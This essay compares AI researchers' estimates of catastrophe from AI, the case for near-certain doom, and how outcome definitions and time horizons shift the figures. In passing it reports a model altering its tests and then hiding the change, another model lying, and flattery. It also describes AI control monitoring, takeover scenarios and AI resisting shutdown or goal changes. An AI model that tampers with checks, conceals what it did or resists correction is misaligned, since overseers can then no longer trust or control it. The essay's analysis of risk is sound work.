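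The Los Angeles Times wrote that "AI optimists" were confident that humans are safe because people test and monitor AI and have usually fixed dangerous problems before disaster struck. Hubinger and Irving put much effort into testing and monitoring AI, but they do not share this confidence.

### Ranges instead of numbers

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and now works on it at Anthropic, gave his p(doom) as 10–90% in July 2023. He is betting that AI can automate much of alignment research, because he thinks judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including this one. He told 80,000 Hours that year that his approach was "pretty likely going to work".

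By January 2026 Leike sounded more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that the problem increasingly looks solvable, though early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning had shown worrying signs. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to cheating on programming tests. He gave no new probability, so his 2023 range can't be taken as his current view.

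In August 2022, Holden Karnofsky wrote about how to align transformative AI if companies developed it very soon. He said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in that scenario under 10% or over 90%. Lists of p(doom) estimates give 10–90% as his personal estimate, but he was judging which views are reasonable, assuming that scenario.

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, are known for AI control, which uses weaker but more trustworthy models to monitor a capable model that may be trying to escape its restrictions. Shlegeris is better known for this work than for any estimate of the risk. Greenblatt thinks the risk could fall to 7% with enough political will and heavy investment in safety, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, and he expects it to be higher under less favourable conditions.

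Rohin Shah's best-known figure is still his 2019 guess of about a 10% chance that AI working against humans would cause extinction. Joe Carlsmith's is above 10%, a revision of the estimate in his 2021 report. Carlsmith doubts how far AI-assisted oversight can go. He thinks, for example, that ordinary crowd workers would struggle to judge new research in string theory even with AI assistance.

### A comment that nearly matched Christiano

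Under Christiano's 2023 list, another researcher, apparently Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, sketched his own numbers. He gave a 60% chance that people would solve alignment before AI took over the world, and a 10% chance that misuse would be existentially bad. He set aside 33% for "Knightian" uncertainty, the chance that events would not fit any of his categories.

His results were 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for a fine outcome and 33% for unknown. Doom includes takeover, so the other three figures add up to 100%. If the 10% for misuse is applied first, takeover is 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 24%, and misuse adds 0.67 × 0.1, or about 7%, which brings doom to 31%. He thought many humans would live reasonably well in about half of the takeovers, which left a 15–20% chance of everyone dying.

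These figures are close to Christiano's 22% for takeover and 20% for most humans dying. The 31% is well below his 46% for a ruined future because the commenter left a third of the probability as unknown. Doom makes up 46% of the 67% that the commenter felt able to sort into categories, which matches Christiano's figure.

The commenter noticed that his estimates were generally similar to Christiano's, but he suspected this showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject rather than confirming the numbers. Christiano answered that his numbers added little to his basic view that AI takeover could really happen and that the world is fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover. The commenter agreed, but he thought disasters without a takeover were much less likely than Christiano did, because derailing the world would take active effort.

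### Exceptions, and who gets asked

Many of these researchers give estimates between 10% and 50%, but not everyone does. The philosopher William MacAskill, who doesn't do oversight research himself, gave 1–10% in 2025. Benjamin Mann, who co-founded Anthropic, which relies heavily on AI feedback to train its models, said 0–10% the same year. David Duvenaud, who used to lead a safety team at Anthropic, said 85%.

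Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, thinks technical alignment is going better than expected, but he still gave a p(doom) of 25% in an interview with Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. By October 2026 he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, as reported in NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. That outcome is narrower than doom, so his estimate seems to have risen, unless the one in three assumes that companies carry on as they are.

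The researchers who speak publicly may also be more worried than the rest. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says the sample isn't representative. Safety staff are over-represented, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews when SMARTmania wrote about them. One interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

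In December 2024 AI Impacts again asked AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey, and the mean was 18%. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, but on these figures an oversight optimist who estimates 10% is no more worried than a typical AI researcher who answers surveys.

| Person and date | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
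|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2019 | Extinction by AI working against humans | Not stated | No extra effort by longtermists | About 10% |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | AI takeover | Not stated | Transformative AI comes very soon | Reasonable views lie within 10–90% |
| Ngo (apparently), 2023 | AI takeover | Not stated | None | 24% |
| Ngo (apparently), 2023 | "Doom" | Not stated | None | 31% |
| Ngo (apparently), 2023 | Everyone dies | Not stated | None | 15–20% |
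| Leike, 2023 | "Doom" | Not stated | Not stated | 10–90% |
| Carlsmith, revised after 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None | Above 10% |
| MacAskill, 2025 | "Doom" | Not stated | Not stated | 1–10% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | All humans killed | Ten years | None | Above 10% |
| Nanda, autumn 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | Not stated | At least 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies | Decided within two to ten years | Possibly that someone builds superintelligence | About 50% |
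| Turner, October 2026 | Humanity killed | Ten years | Possibly that development continues as now | One in three |

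## What Yudkowsky, Soares and others near certainty claim

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central claim is that if any group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and without understanding AI much better than people do now, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in full in Kraus's 2025 review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). They aren't talking about present systems, and they spend little time on when superintelligence might arrive. They think that with a lot more time, people could be in a good position to build it safely.

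### From training to extinction

The argument starts with how developers make AI. They set up billions of numbers, and an algorithm adjusts those numbers over months of training until the system performs well. Developers write ordinary software line by line, but nobody can read an AI's finished numbers and work out what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI as "grown, not crafted", and compare its developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will affect its behaviour. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, Soares gave the example of a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. OpenAI couldn't remove the flattery directly, so it told the model to stop, which largely didn't work.

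Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have goals, but only in the sense that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win. Stockfish needs no feelings to defend its pieces, set traps and change its plans when an opponent gets in the way. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which they wrote with Rob Bensinger and others, argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Companies want AI that can finish large projects, so they will train it to keep going when something blocks its path.

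Training rewards behaviour, however, and the same behaviour can come from many different goals. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up wanting things that helped with this at the time, such as sweet and fatty food, but once they had better technology, they invented junk food and birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar of an AI that learns to be helpful in training. It may want something that only coincided with being helpful during training, and the two could diverge enormously once the AI has more options.

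MIRI's researchers think AI developers have no method for putting a particular goal into a system, or for checking that it is there. They distinguish this from the familiar problem of careless wishes, where a machine does exactly what its developers ask and they regret asking. They think developers are nowhere near being able to build a machine that follows instructions that exactly.

Many people point out that chatbots are mostly friendly and have been getting easier to control. Soares replied on Clearer Thinking that this is not evidence either way, because an AI that cares about people and an AI with odd goals would both learn to behave well in training. He compared it to testing a would-be dictator by putting him in charge of a small village for a week while people watch. He gives more weight to strange cases, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet altering the tests that its code had to pass. When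 a user objected, it apologised, then altered the tests again and hid it better.

This is a good reason not to be reassured too easily, but Soares goes too far. Good behaviour is uninformative only if an AI with odd goals is as likely to show it as an AI without them. The one with odd goals has more ways to slip up, so several years of improvement should count at least a little in favour of the hopeful view.

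Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that an AI with almost any goal other than human welfare would be fatal to people. More energy, materials and computers would help with nearly anything an AI might want, and people need the same resources to live. People could also build a rival superintelligence, which would give the AI a reason to get rid of them. Even if the AI didn't see them as a threat, the waste heat from its factories could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. The AI wouldn't need to be malicious, and MIRI compares it to builders who give no thought to the crabgrass on a construction site. Some economists instinctively expect that an AI would still gain by trading with humans, as a rich country gains by trading with a poor one. MIRI replies that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

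MIRI suggests that a superintelligence could do at least as much as a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times as fast as humans, getting through about two hundred years of thought each week. MIRI accepts that their technology wouldn't advance at that rate, because experiments take time, but still expects them to move extraordinarily fast.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would kill everyone than to predict how, and they don't claim to know how. Adler's review of their book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this with an ice cube in a cup of water, which will melt even though nobody can predict how each molecule will move. Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish will beat a human player even though nobody knows which moves it will make.

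The chess comparison is weaker than it seems because chess players start with equal forces, while a new AI would start with no army or factories of its own. A grandmaster who starts a queen ahead will usually beat Stockfish. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, made a related objection in a September 2026 CNN story carried by Scripps News. He said that blueprints for chemical weapons are freely available, but the weapons are rare because governments control the supply chains, and that engineering a virus is like building Lego without instructions. Soares replied that he was worried about AI that could "start from almost nothing" and end up with better weapons than people have. A clever enough AI could do that, so they disagree about how far intelligence can make up for a weak starting position.

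The last part of the argument is that people would get only one attempt. Developers usually get AI to work by trial and error. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals would try to stop people from changing its goals or switching it off, since either would keep it from achieving them. Tests on weaker systems might not help much, because an AI with no real chance of taking over has a strong reason to behave well until it gets one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, whose faults often appear only when it is too far away to repair.

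Soares also draws on MIRI's research, which looked for simple mathematical models of an AI that would let people correct its goals. People proposed solutions, and he and his colleagues kept finding flaws in them. He took this as a sign that the real problem would be hard too. Neither he nor Yudkowsky thinks other AI systems can solve it for us, which oversight optimists are counting on.

### The figures

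Common lists put Yudkowsky's p(doom) above 95%, usually without giving an outcome, time horizon or condition. The *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, places him and Roman Yampolskiy above the risk of dying from ten pulls of the trigger at Russian roulette, which is about 84% if the player spins the cylinder each time. PauseAI warns readers that people define p(doom) differently and often leave out the time horizon.

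In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, Kevin Roose recalled that at their first meeting Yudkowsky put Roose's chance of dying because of AI at 99.5%. That is odds of 199 to 1, about ten times as high as the 19 to 1 odds of a 95% estimate.

The 99.5% is hard to take literally, because it leaves only half a percentage point for Roose dying of anything else and for the possibility that governments ban superintelligence. An American man in his thirties has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying in any given year, so ordinary causes alone would account for that half point within two or three years. The figure makes more sense as a vivid way of stating the conditional claim.

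AI Impacts lists Yudkowsky's 2022 estimate for artificial general intelligence "killing literally everyone" as approximately 1, based on his essay *AGI Ruin*. But in a footnote to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the book's online supplement, he and Soares reject Geoffrey Hinton's claim that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident, calling that an insane degree of confidence. Yudkowsky hasn't said exactly how confident he is.

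Soares gave a lower figure in 2021 when he commented on Carlsmith's report about power-seeking AI, which AI Impacts records as a 77% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. This may be consistent with near certainty about what superintelligence would do, because an estimate for 2070 also has to account for the chance that superintelligence arrives later or never.

In MIRI's document, the organization's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive near-term policy response. This is the most useful figure for comparison because it has a defined outcome and condition, although it has no time horizon.

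### Why they dislike p(doom)

Yudkowsky has asked people to stop using p(doom), a term many assume he invented. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the thread in which he explained why. He had spent two decades telling people to stop exchanging made-up predictions at parties about when advanced AI would arrive, and he thought they had just switched to exchanging probabilities of doom.

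Yudkowsky said that in practice, p(doom) works like a weird astrological sign. His first objection is that a useful estimate should depend on what people do. He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. He also pointed out that people with the same number can have completely different ideas about how AI works, and that most people have never practised making calibrated forecasts (ones in which things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time). He avoids putting numbers on his own intuitions because he thinks doing so might distort them.

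Yudkowsky has distrusted such numbers since at least 2008, when he advised that "Numbers should come from numbers." He meant that people shouldn't turn a vague impression into something that looks like a calculated probability. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quoted this advice.

Other commenters were not convinced. One thought it would be crazy never to give a final estimate for AI takeover, especially for someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's. Another couldn't tell whose policy he had in mind, or whether preventing extinction meant reducing the risk to zero or to 50%. The second complaint is fair, because answering his preferred question still requires a probability. If a treaty halved the risk, people would have to decide whether that was enough.

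Soares and Yudkowsky give a further reason in the book's supplement, where they call a single p(doom) "defeatist". One person might give a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. If most people meant the second but everybody assumed the first, they might give up on preventing a disaster that they could have prevented. Soares and Yudkowsky also think that people who exchange these numbers lose sight of what the numbers mean. In their view, even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI.

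### "Death with Dignity"

One commenter partly blamed Yudkowsky for the popularity of p(doom), because of a post he published on 1 April 2022. In it, he wrote that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity", since people weren't going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He gave Christiano's schemes no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. Some readers wondered how much of the post was an April Fools' joke. According to a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, only the title and one answer near the end were jokes.

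The post measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds counts the same. Yudkowsky calls each doubling one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about one bit, and so is raising it from 50% to 67%. Getting from 0.1% to 50% would take about ten doublings.

On this scale, a project can make real progress even if survival remains very unlikely, which was Yudkowsky's answer to people who saw no point in carrying on. But the scale doesn't measure how much good a project does. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 67% saves more than 160 times as many lives in expectation as raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%. Yudkowsky recognised this difference, and said he had fought hardest when he was less certain of doom and survival seemed closer to 50%, because effort mattered more then.

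He later insisted that the post was about changing the log odds and never tried to give an absolute number. That is true, but he did joke that doubling humanity's chances of survival would take them from 0% to 0%. If he was rounding to the nearest percent, the chance before doubling was less than a quarter of a percent, so readers understandably came away with a number.

### Whether anyone will stop

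Whether anyone will build superintelligence is a separate question from what would happen if someone did. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were emphatic that people can still avoid the disaster. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, another page of the book's supplement, they write that humanity can put the brakes on AI development. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", which would involve tracking the relevant hardware and restricting advanced AI work to monitored sites, so that governments could shut that work down or ban it worldwide.

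Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, missed this when he wrote that the authors were wrong about doom being inevitable. People who had read the book objected that it repeatedly argues doom can be avoided, and that it treats doom as nearly inevitable only if someone builds superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares both told *Wired* in 2025 that they expect AI to kill them. That is consistent with believing that people could stop building it but probably won't. Soares told Clearer Thinking that most of his hope came from humanity backing off. He thought that if this gave people 30 more years, they might find a way to increase human intelligence, and the smarter humans might then solve alignment.

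Yudkowsky sounded much less hopeful about this in 2022. He wrote that survival was unattainable, and that if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He may have become more hopeful about politics since, or he may be writing differently because he wants readers to act.

In the September 2026 story carried by Scripps News, Soares said that by extinction he meant "the last human drawing the last breath", and that he thought this was the most likely outcome. He gave no probability, and an outcome can be the most likely one at well below 90%, so the remark doesn't show how confident he is that people will fail to stop. He said they have to stop before AI systems control enough robots and factories to do without humans.

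### Others above 90%

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and former MIRI research advisor, has the highest p(doom) on the common lists, at between 99.9% and 99.999999% within the next 100 years, with no further condition. That leaves a chance of survival between one in a thousand and one in a hundred million. The top of this range is well above the 99.999% that Yudkowsky and Soares call insane.

The lists put Connor Leahy, who co-founded the open-source research group EleutherAI, at 90% or more, based on a November 2024 interview about the risk of human extinction. They give no time horizon or condition for his estimate. They put Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, above 90% in April 2025. He was estimating the chance that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends with people losing control of the Earth. His estimate is conditional on such a race,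 and it is for AI takeover, which some humans might survive.

| Person and date | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 | None | 77% |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 (as read by AI Impacts) | Everyone killed | Not stated | Not stated | About 100% |
| Yudkowsky, common lists | "Doom" | Not stated | Not stated | Above 95% |
| Yudkowsky, to Roose (reported 2025) | AI kills Roose | Not stated | Not stated | 99.5% |
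| Leahy, November 2024 | "Doom" | Not stated | Not stated | 90% or more |
| MIRI's research leadership, 2025 | Extinction | Not stated | No aggressive near-term policy response | Above 90% |
| Tegmark, April 2025 | Loss of control | Not stated | A race to artificial general intelligence | Above 90% |
| Yampolskiy, common lists | "Doom" | 100 years | Not stated | 99.9–99.999999% |

### Why reviewers doubt the certainty

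Several reviewers accepted that the danger is serious but thought the argument didn't justify near certainty. One of them, Kraus, argued in December 2025 that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or how the world will change before superintelligence arrives. On the first point, he objected to the book's reliance on evolution, because evolution had no engineers to pause it, run tests and make changes. He also saw no reason to assume a sudden jump from AI that is weak enough to study safely to AI that can kill everyone. If abilities increase gradually, methods that work on one generation might keep working on the next.

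Kraus also found the book's main story implausible. In it, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis as soon as it finishes training, but its developers do no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI regulation. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was publicly reporting misbehaviour by its own models and a former British minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Kraus was right that people would be less oblivious than in the story, but AI development had not stopped.

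The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put numbers on the objection. He listed five points at which humanity might escape, such as developers solving alignment or an early disaster frightening governments into action. Even a 90% chance of failure at each point gives an overall risk of only 59% (0.9 to the power of 5). His own estimates gave a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone.

The multiplication is correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier escapes having failed, but people easily forget this. If alignment had turned out to be hard and warnings had gone unheeded, there would be less reason to expect good luck at the next point. One reader raised this problem, saying that errors in the separate estimates were likely to be correlated. Someone who put each later failure at 98% or 99% would end up much closer to Yudkowsky's estimate.

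*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to the review, argues that the book makes a claim about the world, that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with modern methods, and isn't trying to persuade readers to be more than 90% confident in it. This is a fair description of the book, but it doesn't answer the reviewers, who can ask how strongly the evidence supports a claim whether or not it comes with a percentage.

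*Are you just pessimistic?* replies that people settle on a middling probability because they have heard some hopeful stories and some frightening ones, and argues that this is a bad way to predict anything. Someone could write hundreds of stories in which the world two hundred years from now has exactly eight whales, all of them purple. The stories wouldn't make this likely, because the outcome is too specific to come about unless something powerful is aiming for it. The piece makes the same argument about a superintelligence that happens to be good for people.

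The example is a good argument against counting stories, but developers are trying to produce a good outcome, and nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales. The comparison therefore holds only if developers' efforts have almost no effect on a superintelligence's goals, which is the claim reviewers doubt most.

Yudkowsky's record is another reason for doubt. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari added that an overconfident, serial prophet of doom can still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the book. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their policy depends on near certainty, and write that even someone who can only guess at fifty-fifty has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response.

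## How the definition of doom changes the gap

People who give a p(doom) usually have one of four outcomes in mind: every human dies, most humans die, AI systems take over, or something linked to AI permanently ruins the future. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of most humans dying at 20%, of takeover at 22% and of a ruined future at 46%. A reporter could therefore more than double Christiano's p(doom) by choosing a different outcome, even if his views had not changed.

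News coverage often mixes these outcomes. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* said that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. It then listed estimates from Yampolskiy (99.99%), Elon Musk (about 20%), Amodei (10–25%) and Hinton (10–20%) without saying which outcome each man meant.

### Which outcomes include which

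Extinction is the narrowest of the four definitions. It always includes the death of most humans and the ruin of humanity's future. It doesn't always include takeover, because a war fought with AI-designed weapons could kill everyone while humans were still giving the orders. Takeover and mass death can happen together or separately. AI systems could take over and leave people alive, or terrorists could use AI to kill most people without any AI taking over.

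Christiano counted every takeover as a ruined future, along with the cases where most people die for other reasons. Both choices are debatable. A plague that killed 60% of humanity would leave more than three billion survivors, whose descendants might recover completely. Christiano also wrote that a takeover might not be an objectively terrible future, though he expected it to be pretty bad on average.

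The essay *Varieties of Doom* argues that if AI systems with fairly humanlike minds killed everyone and then colonised the universe, this would be an atrocity, but the future they made might be worth 70% as much as the one humans would have made. An AI that turned all matter into meaningless squiggles would be far worse. So two people could expect the same events and still give different probabilities of a ruined future, because they disagree about which futures are worth having.

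The essay's writer used to give a p(doom) of 12% in private, but decided not to give one in public until people could see which outcomes the number covered. The writer counts seven kinds of doom, some less bad than death and some worse, and thinks people seem to agree more than they do because they shift between these kinds.

### An exchange about 46%

Christiano's odds of a ruined future (46%) are about 3.4 times his odds of mass death (20%). The gap between him and someone who says 90% is a factor of 36 in odds if doom means mass death, but less than 11 if it means a ruined future.

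The reader who was surprised by Christiano's 46% had an estimate of 80–90%, and remarked that the two of them weren't as far apart as they had seemed. The reader said this in passing, while looking for a short name for the 46%. "AI risk" seemed wrong because, in Christiano's view, the risk mostly wasn't "from AI". Somebody suggested calling it existential risk driven by explosive technological growth.

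If Christiano's number had been 20%, the reader's odds would have been 16 to 36 times as high as his. With 46%, they were about 5 to 11 times as high. Nobody had produced a new argument, so the whole reduction in the gap came from learning what Christiano was counting. But the reader still gave humanity only a 10–20% chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake, compared with Christiano's 54%.

### How often a takeover would kill most people

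Christiano gave 22% to a takeover and 11% to most humans dying because of one, which seems to imply that half of takeovers kill most people. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* collects readers' charts of his estimates and warns that some of the flows between outcomes are guesses. A reader who had made a similar chart later realised that it encouraged a mistake.

Christiano's 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while his 22% covers takeovers at any time. An AI might take over in the eighth year but not kill most people until the thirtieth, when it clears their land for factories. The 22% would include that takeover, but the 11% would leave out the deaths. The share of takeovers that kill most people is therefore at least half. If there were another 3% chance of a takeover that killed most people after the ten years, the share would be 14 out of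 22, or 64%.

Christiano's other remarks suggest that he didn't mean much more than half. In two exchanges with Soares, he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. The chance that it would kill most of humanity, more than four billion people, can't be higher than that. "About half" seems a fair reading, though his numbers are too loose for a firmer conclusion.

### Whether an AI would care slightly

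Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence that took over would almost certainly kill everyone. This disagreement would remain even if everybody agreed on definitions.

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), Soares and Christiano argued about whether an AI would kill people. Like the later book, the essay argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them by taking resources they need to live. Soares accepts that an AI that cared about people enough could let them live. But he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

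Christiano thought the essay had skipped the main question, because an AI would give up so little by sparing people. He guessed that it would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach by killing them, mostly because keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI with equally messy preferences might easily care that much about the civilisation that built it.

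Christiano also pointed out that humans, the only intelligent minds we can examine, care a little about creatures too weak to bargain with them. Yudkowsky attributes this kindness to things that happened to be true of humans, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict each other. Christiano replied that a long list of such causes makes humans less likely to be an exception. If ten separate accidents each add a little kindness, another kind of mind will probably have a few such accidents of its own. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind.

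Soares doubted that humans have the sort of kindness that would help people if an AI shared it. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI with a similar attitude might care about people and still remake them into something it preferred.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt near certainty, because it needs only one of many possible motives to survive training. But the human example isn't very comforting, since people care a little about animals and still kill billions of them every year for food. The comparison helps only if sparing humans would be as small a sacrifice as Christiano thinks, and he thought it might not be during a war. He thought the most likely cause of human deaths was AI systems fighting each other, when a delay of a few days could decide who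 wins. He also thought a fairly weak AI might kill people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of beating them.

Soares was less certain that an AI takeover would kill everyone than his public statements suggest. He told Christiano that he hadn't really tried to quantify his confidence and wasn't sure he would go above 90%. This is in tension with MIRI's 2025 estimate of a more than 90% chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response. If AI kills everyone only by taking over, that estimate requires probabilities above 90% both for takeover and for everyone dying afterwards. Soares may have become more confident since talking to Christiano.

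### What counts as dying

Soares found it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens. He didn't confidently rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. But he saw no plausible way for humanity to continue without first going through something he would call death, such as a fire that consumed everyone's bodies.

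One commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families get killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so it matters whether a warning of near-certain death is true. Soares replied that he would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought this outcome unlikely. Another reader had assumed nearly everyone in the debate expected an unaligned AI to kill all humans, and was left unsure whether p(doom) meant the chance of unaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of bad outcomes in general.

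### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed estimate of how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took over. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guessed that about 50% of people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction, which he defined as all humans dying within 300 years because of the takeover. He didn't count it as death if an AI copied someone's mind into a computer and that person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. Soares might call some of these cases extinction.

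Greenblatt thought the largest source of extinction risk was industrial expansion, in which AI systems build so much that they boil the oceans or take the planet apart. He gave about an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, because they cared a little about people or because somebody else, such as aliens, would reward them for it. He gave about a 20% chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough, for instance because several AI systems were racing each other. Together, these estimates give people roughly a 70% chance of being safe from expansion (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He raised this a little because some AI systems might care a lot about people, or might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate was a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

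He added about 4% for extinction caused by AI systems that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. The takeover itself might also be deadly, since a plague could remove anyone able to fight back. If expansion didn't kill everyone, he expected the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Together, these risks give his 25% estimate for extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die, which brings the average share killed across all cases to about half.

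Readers disputed the claim that an AI that cared slightly about humans would spend a small share of its resources on them. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one wrote that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that liked having humans around might still always prefer what it could do with one more galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different sort of caring, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His example shows that such caring is possible, but not that training an AI would produce it.

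Another reader thought a takeover would kill either very few people or nearly everyone, as airliner crashes tend to. The reader argued that people would fight back if, say, the oceans began to boil, so for the death toll to fall in between, an AI would have to be strong enough to defeat them but stop before killing everyone. This reader expected a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. If that is right, it makes little practical difference whether doom is defined as "most humans die" or "every human dies".

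Greenblatt later became somewhat less hopeful, raising his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If that 25% also refers to expansion alone, as his wording suggests, his total estimate for extinction after a takeover would be about a third.

He doesn't think any of this should change what people do, since a takeover would be terrible even if everyone survived. Christiano said much the same about his own priorities. Christiano also thought that insisting death was certain after a takeover added little to the case for caution and made pessimists look unreasonable.

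### Each side's figures for takeover and extinction

Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within a ten-year period, but he never gave a separate probability of literal extinction. Extinction over the same ten years can't be more likely than that. One reader guessed that everyone would die in fewer than 70% of the cases in which most people die, which would put the probability of extinction below 14%.

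Other people's extinction estimates depend heavily on how deadly they think a takeover would be. Someone who put loss of control at 90%, the bottom of Tegmark's range, and accepted Greenblatt's one-in-four chance of extinction given a takeover would estimate about a 23% chance of extinction. That is less than half the 50% estimate of Irving, an oversight optimist. If Irving expects extinction to come only from takeovers, he can't accept Greenblatt's ratio, because his 50% would require a 200% chance of takeover. He must think takeovers are at least twice as deadly as Greenblatt does, or expect much of the extinction risk to come from something else, such as people misusing AI.

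Switching from extinction to takeover does little to narrow the gap between Christiano and MIRI. If MIRI's estimate is 90%, its odds are at least 36 times his for extinction and about 32 times his for takeover. The ratio falls to about 11 for a ruined future, but much of that drop comes from disasters that don't involve a takeover, which aren't what the two sides mainly argue about. The estimates also differ in their conditions, since Christiano allows for the precautions he expects and MIRI assumes no aggressive policy response.

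| Person and date | Period and condition | AI takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Extinction within ten years of powerful AI; expected precautions | 22% (stated) | At most 20%, perhaps below 14% (inferred) |
| Irving, October 2026 | Decided within two to ten years; possibly assumes superintelligence | At least 50%, if all the deaths come from takeover (inferred) | About 50% (stated) |
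| Tegmark, April 2025 | No period; a race to artificial general intelligence | Above 90% (stated) | About 23% or more, using Greenblatt's ratio (inferred) |
| MIRI's research leadership, 2025 | No period; no aggressive policy response | Above 90%, if all the deaths come from takeover (inferred) | Above 90% (stated) |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No period; superintelligence built with methods like today's | Nearly certain (inferred) | Nearly certain (stated without a number) |

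## How the time horizon changes the gap

Two people can mean the same thing by doom and still give very different estimates because they have different periods in mind. Christiano's 4% covers one year, Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers ten, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no period. A longer period can only add risk, so an optimist's one-year estimate will look low beside a pessimist's undated one even if the two agree about everything.

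### Dates, starting events and undated claims

Some estimates run to a calendar date. Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35–40%, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). Others start from an event, such as Christiano's 2023 estimate for mass death, which covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives. If such AI arrived in 2045 and killed everyone in 2054, Christiano's period would include the deaths, but an estimate that runs to 2050 would not. Many p(doom) estimates have neither a date nor a starting event, and seem to cover all of the future.

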